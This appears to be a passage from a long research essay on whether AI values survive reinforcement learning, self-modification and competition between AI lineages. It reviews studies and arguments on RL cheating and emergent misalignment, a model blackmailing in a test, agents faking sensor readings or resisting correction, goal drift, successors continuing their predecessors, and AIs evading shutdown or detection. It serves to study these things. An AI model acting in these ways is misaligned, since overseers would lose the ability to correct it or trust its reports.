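Both teams trained their models on fixed examples rather than with RL. Anthropic has since used the method in RL on its own coding tasks, where it reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists it among "moderately promising" ways to make reward-seeking and similar motives less likely.

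The unwanted behaviour can still return if a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved after prompts similar in form to the training prompt, including innocent ones and ones with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included written reasoning, made the misbehaviour rarer but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that more of the behaviour returns when a prompt makes the model's internal activity more like its activity under the inoculation prompt. That could help developers search for dangerous prompts before release.

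Other versions of the method also have drawbacks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model an invented "quarantine" marker earlier in training and used it in place of an ordinary instruction. Before the researchers trained this model on risky advice, none of their four test prompts produced more than 2% misaligned answers. Afterwards, every prompt with a cue such as "quarantine mode" made misalignment more common. *Inoculation Adapters* replaced the instruction with a small set of extra network weights that produce the unwanted trait during training. The basic version strongly suppressed that trait but kept less of the trait the researchers wanted.

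These experiments removed bad traits, but a developer could use the same idea to protect a good one. If exploring wastes time in arithmetic tasks, the developer could tell the model in those prompts to answer directly, without investigating. Incurious answers would then follow the instruction, and training on them should do less to make the model incurious elsewhere. However, the model might lose its curiosity whenever a prompt looks like one of these tasks, and users often ask for direct answers. An interest in humans might be harder to protect this way. The developer would have to tell the model that people do not matter in a particular task, and a model that learned to treat people as unimportant after certain cues would be more dangerous than one that sometimes failed to explore.

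### Establish the value before reinforcement learning

The rich-get-richer effect can strengthen or weaken a value even if RL neither rewards nor penalises it. Geodesic showed this with a toy model that chooses among a few actions. At each step, training raises the score of action *i* by an amount proportional to:

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the action, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. If actions A and B earn the same reward *r*, the log of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to:

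(p_A − p_B)(r − r̄)

While some attempts still fail, *r* is above the average, so each success strengthens the action that produced it. The model more often tries whichever of the two actions starts out more common, so that action pulls further ahead.

Suppose a model solves a problem by curious investigation in 30% of its attempts, solves it by a routine method in 10% and fails in the other 60%. By the time failures have fallen to 5%, these equations put curious investigation at 87% and the routine method at 8%. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to 1 to about 11 to 1, although the grader never rewarded curious investigation more. If curious investigation had started at 10% and the routine method at 30%, curious investigation would have fallen to 8%. Real RL uses a limited number of random attempts, so a lucky run of early successes can also decide which method becomes dominant.

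In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating succeeds on all of them, so enough training overcomes any head start for honest work. Geodesic also simulated models with good and bad motives that behaved identically during training. The motive that was more common at the start came to dominate, and the training results did not show which one it was. Geodesic presents these examples as aids to intuition, not as proof that large language models behave this way.

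RL can reinforce only what a model tries, so a value also has to show up in its behaviour often enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behaviour can be before RL fails to reinforce it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In most games a key opens a chest, but in a few the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to try the hammer. Some models were trained on games in which players made this switch fairly often, and others on games in which players hardly ever did.

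The form of RL they used compares several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them. What matters is therefore the number of groups in which at least one attempt uses the new behaviour and wins. If each attempt has a probability *p* of doing so, and there are *G* groups of *N* attempts, the expected number is:

G × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

With about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about 10% with ten groups and about 90% with 80. If useful curiosity appears in one attempt in 1,000 and each group has 16 attempts, it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 successful ones. If it appears in one attempt in 100,000, it would take about 220,000. The figure of 35 is specific to these tiny models and changed with the learning rate and model size, so it is not a target for commercial systems.

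None of 90 runs learned to switch when players in the training games had done so in at most 1 of every 232 such decisions. RL continued to reward the key, which cut the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level did learn to switch. Successful runs usually learned to switch for all nine obstacles in the test, including some on which they had almost never tried the alternative. A general habit of trying something else can therefore grow from successes on a few problems. But Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues rewarded only winning, so the result doesn't suggest that the models came to value trying new things.

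To make a value common before RL, developers can train the model on example answers from another model, the teacher, that already has it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that this can transfer more than the developers intend. They studied two flaws that Google's Gemini had acquired this way, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in an artificial test. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed the flaws, but leaving those prompts out did not. They conclude that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it. A company with one reliably curious model could therefore use it to teach the next, but might also pass on unnoticed faults.

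Later training can still undo this work. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless further training could erase a deliberately installed behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. Restoring a value after RL is an alternative, but the repair can be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. Tests of a restored value therefore need to include prompts that resemble the training that weakened it.

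### Describe the value in words

Companies also write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, includes curiosity, warmth and courage among the traits of a healthy character. It treats care for other people and truth-seeking as two distinct values. Claude is supposed to care about the people it talks to and those its actions affect, whether or not they are interesting. Anthropic admits in the constitution that training may not produce this character. The constitution also gives priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, so that people can correct the model if training has given it the wrong values.

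One advantage of SpaceXAI's emphasis on truth is that graders can check many factual claims, so a model should rarely lose reward for being accurate. Care for people is harder to grade, but Anthropic asks for it separately from curiosity, whereas Musk expects it to follow from curiosity. Claude's concern for people could therefore continue even when it had nothing left to learn from them.

A written description does not guarantee that a model will match it. Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X, to show how a chance trait can spread after a company releases a model.

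Some evidence suggests that training models on reasons for good behaviour has benefits that can survive RL. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), cited by Jagadeesh and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents explaining why an AI should behave well. These models did better in new situations than models trained only on examples of good behaviour, and some of the benefit survived later RL. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* found the same advantage for reasons over examples alone in toy models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses a related worry, that models trained on many accounts of AIs turning on humans will learn to behave that way.

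Training on documents seems better at creating a new association than at breaking an old one. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that such training failed to stop misalignment from spreading when RL taught a model to cheat. To test an association the model did not already have, the researchers wrote roughly 19,000 documents saying that AIs that cheat are consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions only by their results. Training on these documents and then learning to cheat through RL made the model significantly more consequentialist than either step alone.

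By the same method, a developer could write thousands of documents in which curious AIs protect people, and then reward curiosity in RL, which might also strengthen concern for humans. This would be most likely to work if the model did not already associate curiosity with something else, such as fictional scientists who experiment on people.

A public description also has a drawback, because a reward-seeker can learn from it what its graders want. A model that had read Anthropic's constitution could show care for people only because it expected care to score well. The method that detected reward-seeking in o3 could test for this. One copy of the model would believe that graders reward care, and the other that they reward indifference. If both copies still showed care, that would be better evidence that the care didn't depend on reward than kind answers from a model that knew the company wanted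 kindness.

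## Check whether the system would keep the value when it can change itself

A system that can rewrite its own program, or train its replacement, could undo whatever its developers achieved in training. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known reason to think that it would keep its terminal goals. He argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the system wants it. Suppose an AI that loves books considers a change that would make it want to burn them. It judges the change by its present goal, so it refuses because the change would lead to burnt books. Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", but it is an instrumental goal, because the system protects its goals only to achieve them.

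The argument applies to bad goals as much as to good ones. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maker considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, so even an excellent case for ecosystems would not persuade it.

There are exceptions. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three:

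- The goal might refer to the utility function itself, for example by requiring that it hold the value zero.
- The system might delete part of a very long utility function to save storage, if it expects never to use that part.
- The system might give itself a desire for costly revenge and reveal this to its enemies, in order to deter them.

He regards all three cases as odd. But the second could matter to humans if Schmidhuber is right that AIs will leave for space, since an AI that never expected to meet people again might delete its detailed concern for them. The 2021 paper adds a case in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to change its goal. Obeying could then be the better way to get paperclips made.

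### Which agents protect their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their model, each action can affect the world and also replace the agent's own utility function. The agent adds up the utility it expects at every future step, multiplying by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. They define three kinds of agent:

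- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if changing itself would not affect them.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

At time *t*, the hedonistic agent maximises:

E[ sum over k ≥ t of γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(history up to k) ]

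The other two maximise:

E[ sum over k ≥ t of γ^(k−t) × u_t(history up to k) ]

They differ only in the predictions behind E.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug allowing it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it gets 1 for each win, wins half its games, and has a γ of 0.9. Leaving its goal alone is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. To the hedonistic agent, using the bug is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible total, so it uses the bug and stops caring about chess. The realistic agent predicts that after using the bug it would have no reason to play well. If it would then win only 10% of its games, using the bug is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 by its present goal, so it doesn't use it. The ignorant agent expects to win half its games either way, so it is indifferent and might use the bug by accident.

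Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold generally. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will also be best for that original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent would change itself only for a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

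Their theorem has limits that matter for an interest in humans. The chess agent might keep its goal but tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. Similarly, an AI whose goal depended on sensor readings of happy people could keep the goal and fake the readings. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. A realistic agent given the wrong goal also resists its designers' corrections. Even an agent designed to learn gradually what people want could fail, because it may prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.

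### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue, so she never neglects a goal she has at the time.

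A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but chooses something that will prevent it. This is convincing if Marian judges future outcomes by her current goal, as a realistic agent does. The paper is right that an intelligent agent need not work that way, so goal preservation is a prediction about one kind of agent and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

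Another commenter expects AIs to be of this kind because people roughly are, current AIs seem to be a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. Someone defending the paper finds this plausible but notes that the argument is narrower than Omohundro's, which was supposed to cover even AIs unlike any that exist today.

### Why a drive has less protection than an end

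Even a perfectly realistic agent protects only what its utility function contains. Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases, restore forests and keep a city supplied with power, and training has also given it a curiosity drive. Each year the drive makes it run 100 investigations, each taking 1 unit of effort. Thirty of them each contribute 3 units to its other goals.

The AI could replace the drive with a calculation of the value of information. It would then run only 40 investigations, including 25 of the useful ones, and spend 5 units on the calculation:

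| | With the drive | With the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations per year | 100 | 40 |
| Benefit to its other ends | 90 | 75 |
| Cost | 100 | 45 |
| Net benefit | −10 | 30 |

If the AI cares only about diseases, forests and electricity, it removes the drive, because that gains it 40 units a year. Suppose it also values each investigation for its own sake at *d* units. Keeping the drive is then worth 100*d* − 10 and removing it is worth 40*d* + 30, so the AI keeps it whenever *d* is greater than 2/3. At *d* = 2, the totals are 190 and 110, so the AI stays curious even though it loses 40 units a year on its other goals.

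A system that values discovery might still get rid of its urge to investigate if it could make just as many discoveries by following a plan, because the urge is only one way of making them. People are different because they tend to approve of their own curiosity, as the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out. An AI could have the urge to investigate without approving of it.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about exploration. Engineers often make agents explore by having them occasionally act at random, but this usually lowers the agent's expected utility. A realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring. This could be a mistake even by its own goals. An AI that wrongly believes a valley contains nothing useful will see no reason to go there, so it will never find out that it was wrong. A sensible AI would allow for such errors and keep exploring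 to some extent, but only as a means to its goals.

An interest in humans could disappear in the same way. A dieter who could delete an appetite for cake would probably do so, and an AI might treat a trained fondness for human company as a distraction from its work and delete it.

### Ends that conflict or change their meaning

The distinction between ends and drives is clearest for a system with a tidy list of goals. Real systems will probably be messier, and four kinds of mess could change a value even while the system tries to protect its goals.

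A system's goals can conflict, as with Omohundro's example of a robot that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much each matters. He expects self-improving systems to resolve these conflicts, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay to travel between them forever without ending up anywhere better.

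But settling a conflict between goals can remove a value in practice. Suppose an AI spends half its time on people and half on building factories, depending on which goal is more active that day. It then decides to combine the goals into a weighted sum, with 49% on people and 51% on factories. If each goal's value grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, the best plan gives people nothing, as in the earlier calculation of humans' share. The interest in people is still in the formula, but it no longer affects what the AI does.

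Some ends are active only in certain contexts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of language models that inherited a preference for owls. The last models in the chains mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers about animals when given their usual opening instruction, and in none without it. With the instruction removed, their internal activity still showed a little over a quarter of the shift measured in the original owl-loving models. When the researchers added the last models' shift to an untrained model, it mentioned owls in 19% of answers even without the instruction, so the preference was still present in the last models but inactive.

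If an AI's concern for people depends on context, that concern might not influence how the AI changes itself. A model might care about people during conversations but not while editing training code, and it would probably be editing code when it decided what to change.

An AI can also outgrow the concepts that define its goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being an agent's model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces its ontology, its old goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and it has to settle on one before it can plan. One way to translate the goal is:

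U_new(n) = sum over o of P(o | n) × U_old(o)

Here *n* is a state of the world as the new ontology describes it, *o* is a state in the old one, and P(o | n) is how far *n* counts as *o*. P is hard to choose because two translations could agree about every human who has ever lived but disagree about whether a simulated person counts as human. An AI that wanted humans to flourish would have a reason to translate its goal carefully, but its old goal might not determine which translation was right. If it chose the one that counts simulated people as human, it could satisfy its interest in humans with the simulations that Alexander feared, which would take few resources to run.

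Finally, a means can become an end through long use. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this intrinsification and give money and power as examples of instrumental goals that an AI might adopt permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that likes code that uses memory elegantly because such code once served a goal the AI no longer has. An AI that can already change itself should try to stop a means from becoming an end, because the new end would compete with its present ones. If the means became an end before the AI could change itself, the AI will protect it. Both curiosity and a desire for power could last in this way.

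### Goal drift in language-model agents

Current language models may not be consistent enough for the theory to apply to them. Arike and colleagues tested whether such models could even keep to a goal they had been given. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. For 30 steps, each model then received news articles and emails that pressed it towards the other goal, though none directly told it to change. To measure drift, they compared the share of the budget that the model spent on stocks suited to its assigned goal with and without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. They ran each test 20 times.

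When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything else greatly reduced drift. The pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, one email argued that higher profits would help pension funds.

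The team also looked for early signs of intrinsification. They told models to minimise emissions but to pursue profits first, as a temporary step towards that goal. Three of the four models drifted substantially when it was time to switch back to minimising emissions, and they drifted further the longer they had pursued profits. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

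Further tests suggested that the models were copying their earlier behaviour. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token caused much less drift. Filling the models' earlier replies with one repeated nonsense sentence caused more, because models tended to continue the pattern. This explanation is tentative, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If it is right, the models had not come to value profit for its own sake and were pursuing it out of something closer to habit.

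Newer models resisted the original pressure almost completely. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. They then had other models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal in their instructions. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones.

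In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in a model's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched to the new one. This kind of persistence is not evidence that a system values its goal, because the models just kept doing what they had done before.

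Drift from instructions can also be a sign that a trained value has persisted. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another. When the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check and comments in the code urged more security, GPT-5 mini disobeyed in all ten runs by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments urged speed. In a test about privacy, however, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted away from protecting it, exporting people's records without anonymising them after comments argued that the full data were more useful.

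None of these agents could rewrite itself. Arike and colleagues point out that their experiments covered only goals given in instructions, not goals learned in training. They also cite earlier evidence that some models have acted to preserve their values during training without being told to.

### Values passed to successors

Everitt's agents can choose their next utility function directly, which makes their goals easy to protect. A language model that trains its successor has a harder job, because training has spread its values across billions of numbers that nobody, including the model, can fully read. Omohundro expected AIs to respond by working out exactly what their goals are before changing themselves, but an AI could get its own goals wrong. It would also have to train the successor to share those goals and check that it wasn't just behaving well during tests. Human developers face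 the same problems in aligning AI, and the AI would have to solve them again for each generation.

Small errors add up. If each successor has a probability *f* of keeping a value, the probability that it lasts *n* generations is:

fⁿ

If *f* is 99%, the value has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations. For a 90% chance, *f* would need to be about 99.9%.

The owl experiment measured this kind of loss when no one was trying to prevent it. Vo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed every answer that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, then used that copy to train the next, for ten generations. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation trained on numbers, then by about a tenth per generation on average, reaching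 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The loss slowed over time, so the experiment cannot show whether the preference would eventually disappear. The researchers also chose two of the three starting models because many of their answers passed the filter, so other chains might lose the preference faster. Still, a value can pass to a successor through data that seem unrelated to it.

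Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether models would try to pass themselves on. They trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" means for an AI, with a separate version for each of five definitions. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. Each version then imagined that it had built a more capable successor and had to choose whether the successor should be its own continuation, obey the model or follow the human operator. The results, averaged over the five models, were:

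| What "I" meant in training | Successor continues the model | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 96% |
| The running process | 10% | 86% |
| The model's weights | 11% | 85% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 41% |
| Its goal | 44% | 46% |
| Its model family | 48% | 43% |

A model that identifies with its goal or preferences can therefore favour a successor that shares them, without having been trained to. However, identifying with a goal made models only 8 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace that goal. The models' answers also depended heavily on how the choice was worded. When Hao and Ho asked models without special training whether a successor should have the models' own preferences or different ones, they chose their own in 98% of answers. All the questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, so the results don't show what a model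 would do if it controlled a training run. The researchers also trained each version only once.

An AI that wants its values to last may still take large risks with them. Suppose a successor has a probability *f* of keeping the present system's goal, and would achieve *G* times as much if it kept the goal and nothing if it lost it. An AI that values outcomes in proportion to how much is achieved should build the successor whenever *f* × *G* is greater than 1. If *G* is 10, it should accept a successor with only a 20% chance of sharing its goal. An AI that cared only about whether humanity survived would have less to gain from greater power and more reason to wait until it could check its successor's values. But waiting would be harder if it had rivals that put less effort into preventing drift.

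## Calculate what the value costs when AI systems compete

An AI could protect its values perfectly and still lose most of its influence, because a rival with different values might grow faster. This competition is between lineages, which are groups of AI systems that share an inherited design or policy, such as one company's model family. How long a value lasts then depends on how much growth a lineage gives up by acting on it.

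### Whether AI lineages evolve by natural selection

Natural selection does not require genes, or even living things. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
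- Differences in reproduction: some variants spread faster than others.

AI lineages already partly meet these conditions. Companies train different models, and customers adapt them further. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse data, designs and training tasks, or train a new model on an older one's answers (distillation). A model that attracts more customers runs on more chips and brings in more money to train its successor. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe lineages as competing for computing power, capital and attention, and note that none of them has to intend to reproduce.

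The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that a process can meet all three conditions and still be only weakly Darwinian. Selection is strongest when traits pass from parents to offspring in small steps, and when success depends on those traits rather than on luck. AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign systems from scratch, so a trait can jump between lineages or disappear for reasons unrelated to any competitive disadvantage it causes. Because there are only a few leading companies, a bad investment or a shortage of chips could matter more to their success than their models' values.

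Borrowing doesn't necessarily protect a value, though. A company that copied a curious rival's best methods would not have to copy the curiosity.

### How a small cost adds up

Imagine two lineages that are identical except that one has a value that costs it a fraction *c* of its growth. If the rival multiplies by *g* in a generation, the lineage with the value multiplies by (1 − c)g. The ratio between them therefore changes by the same factor every time, as it did for two motives competing in training. If they start at the same size, the first lineage's size relative to its rival after *n* generations is:

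(1 − c)ⁿ

Its share of the total is:

(1 − c)ⁿ / [1 + (1 − c)ⁿ]

Starting from 50%, this gives:

| Cost per generation | Share after 100 generations | Share after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | 38% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

An AI that gave humans a thousandth of its resources, as in the earlier calculation of humans' share, would be in the first row if it grew in proportion to the resources it had left. An AI that gave up only a billionth would take about 700 million generations to fall to half its rival's size.

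How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. 100 generations would take 50 years if companies replaced their models every six months, but just over three months if AIs trained a successor every day. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short once AIs develop new AIs, and thinks millions could pass within a human lifetime.

The calculation assumes that the value reduces growth by the same fraction every generation. That is reasonable for a system that keeps investigating things that bring it no benefit, but less so for one that only leaves Earth alone, because Earth would be an ever smaller part of what a growing lineage could use. If the reduction starts at 1% and halves every generation, the lineage's share never falls below about 49%.

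It also assumes that growth never ends. If the lineages had claimed all available resources after 50 generations and none could take another's, a lineage with a 1% disadvantage would keep 38% of them permanently.

The value also has to be inherited faithfully. If systems sometimes lose it, as in the chains of owl-loving models, its share falls faster. But the value can also spread to the rival lineage. If 0.1% of the rival's systems adopted it each generation, a value that slows growth by 1% would settle at a share of 10% (0.1% divided by 1%). At that share, new adopters offset the loss from slower growth.

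Finally, nobody compensates AIs for the disadvantage of having the value. If people gave extra business or computing power to AIs that had it, *c* would fall and could even become negative, in which case the value would spread.

Real lineages also differ in many ways at once. A lineage that grew 2% faster because of better engineering could lose 1% of growth by keeping the value and still reach a 73% share after 100 generations. But it would have to keep its engineering advantage for the whole period while rivals tried to copy it.

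### Bostrom's argument that competition could eliminate what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives an early version of the argument, applied to human minds rather than AI models. Bostrom imagined a future in which people can upload their minds into computers and copy them. Some uploads would keep doing things they enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, art, friendship and scientific discovery, while others would do nothing but work. If "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" turned out to be the most successful way to live, the workers would make more copies of themselves and gradually displace everyone else.

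In another of his scenarios, uploads buy specialised modules for arithmetic, language and even personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, so they fall behind. Eventually the economy might consist of extremely capable systems, with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

Bostrom argues that the survival of human hobbies over thousands of years doesn't show that they would survive competition among AIs. He says humans are not adapted to the modern world. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but few people want that, and human generations are too long for evolution to have changed this. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so any that wanted to multiply would soon outnumber those that didn't.

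Displays that seem useless can also help animals compete. Only a healthy peacock can survive with a large tail, so the tail shows peahens which males are fit. An AI might similarly make impressive discoveries to prove its ability to customers. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which AIs that reproduce by copying don't need. Second, advanced beings could prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them. Third, many displays that take great effort have no value in themselves. Companies already test AI models before buying them, so a love of discovery would be an inefficient way for a model to show its ability.

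Bostrom also separates two meanings of being outcompeted. A group might lose its resources and die out, or it might survive and even grow while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose a rival grows by 10% per generation, and holding the value leaves a lineage 1% smaller each generation than it would otherwise be. The lineage still grows by 8.9% per generation. After 100 generations it is about 5,000 times its original size, although its share has fallen to 27%.

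This distinction matters for the proposal that an AI's interest in humans would protect them. A lineage that wanted humans to flourish could keep them alive with a tiny and shrinking share of the universe if it could defend that share. Bostrom doubts that it could hold off much stronger competitors forever, although he thinks it might survive by joining a winning alliance. He would regard even a safe but shrinking share as a disaster, because the other groups would use up resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

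Competition could also change behaviour long before it changed any lineage's share, because a lineage might give up a value if it predicted that keeping it would lead to defeat.

Bostrom does not claim that any of this will happen. He wants to weaken the belief that evolution naturally leads to better things, and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that valued activities will be less fit. That assumption is especially uncertain for curiosity, because a drive to explore can help a limited agent, as it did the simulated birds. An interest in humans is easier to classify as a disadvantage if the AI no longer needs anything from them.

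### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks brought the argument closer to the present by applying it to companies and armed forces that use AI agents. His first premise is that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, which he defines as behaviour that helps a system to spread, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend to be selfish. A lion that kills another male's cubs isn't trying to spread its genes, but lions that do this have more offspring. His second premise is that competition will weaken developers' efforts to control which AIs succeed.

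One of his examples compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable. It will therefore tend to do better, even if it rarely breaks the law. This assumes that the AI is good at judging when it will get caught. An overconfident AI could lose more from fines and departing customers than it gained.

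Hendrycks also lists traits that could help an AI to spread, whatever its makers built it to do. These include being useful and merely appearing useful, for example by telling users what they already believe. An AI that is hard to switch off without disrupting a business will outlast one that is easy to replace. An AI that gains influence and resources can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep using it.

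He argues that building some altruistic AIs is therefore not enough, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. The growth arithmetic supports this if altruism puts an AI at a lasting disadvantage. But it doesn't show that altruism is such a disadvantage in a market where people decide which AIs to buy.

### Whether people are domesticating AI

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AIs will evolve, but then predicts the results of a much narrower kind. Selfishness is common in wild animals because nobody chooses which ones breed, whereas many dog breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders let aggressive dogs have few or no puppies. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. As with dogs, people decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw.

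The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) also argues, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that people select AI for usefulness. Living things evolved a desire for dominance because they had to keep themselves alive and compete for resources. Language models did not have to do either, and users prefer the ones that satisfy their requests. He therefore expects AI to become submissive rather than selfish. He thinks its main danger is that it will flatter people and encourage unhealthy beliefs, which he says has already contributed to cases of psychosis and suicide.

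These are good objections to the claim that competition must produce AIs that want power. They give less reason to expect curiosity to survive, because breeders preserve only the traits they want. Someone who pays an AI to repair a billing system may like it to investigate strange errors, but won't want to pay for its research into volcanoes. As in training, curiosity beyond what was useful would be a disadvantage. Concern for users would do better, since people like assistants that treat them well. But a dog can be devoted to its owner and indifferent to everyone else, and an AI could similarly be considerate to its customers without wanting the rest of humanity to survive.

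Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. In both cases the people doing the selecting would get what they wanted, but others might suffer.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. But they think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Farmers don't make cows or crops harder to control by selecting them for milk or size, but developers might make AIs harder to control by selecting them for intelligence.

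In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have spent decades making chess computers more capable without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program has no information about people or how it was made. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that developers have strong incentives to build AIs that do have such information. They also accept that a selfish AI with this information would try to subvert the selection, but they think this argument assumes the selfishness that Hendrycks was trying to explain.

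Müller and colleagues also object that many different people now do the selecting. A company may want an obedient model, but a social media platform may prefer one that holds users' attention, and a criminal one that gets past security filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people are choosing traits for their own purposes. Many breeders with different tastes are also less likely to produce one dominant type, just as dog breeders have produced many kinds of dog.

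Whether this counts as breeding makes little difference to whether a value survives. An AI's honesty can disappear because advertisers prefer effective lies, even if no AI ever reproduces by itself. Boudry's reply does weaken the prediction that every lineage will develop in the same direction. A value could survive in one lineage if its customers like it and other lineages can't take them away.

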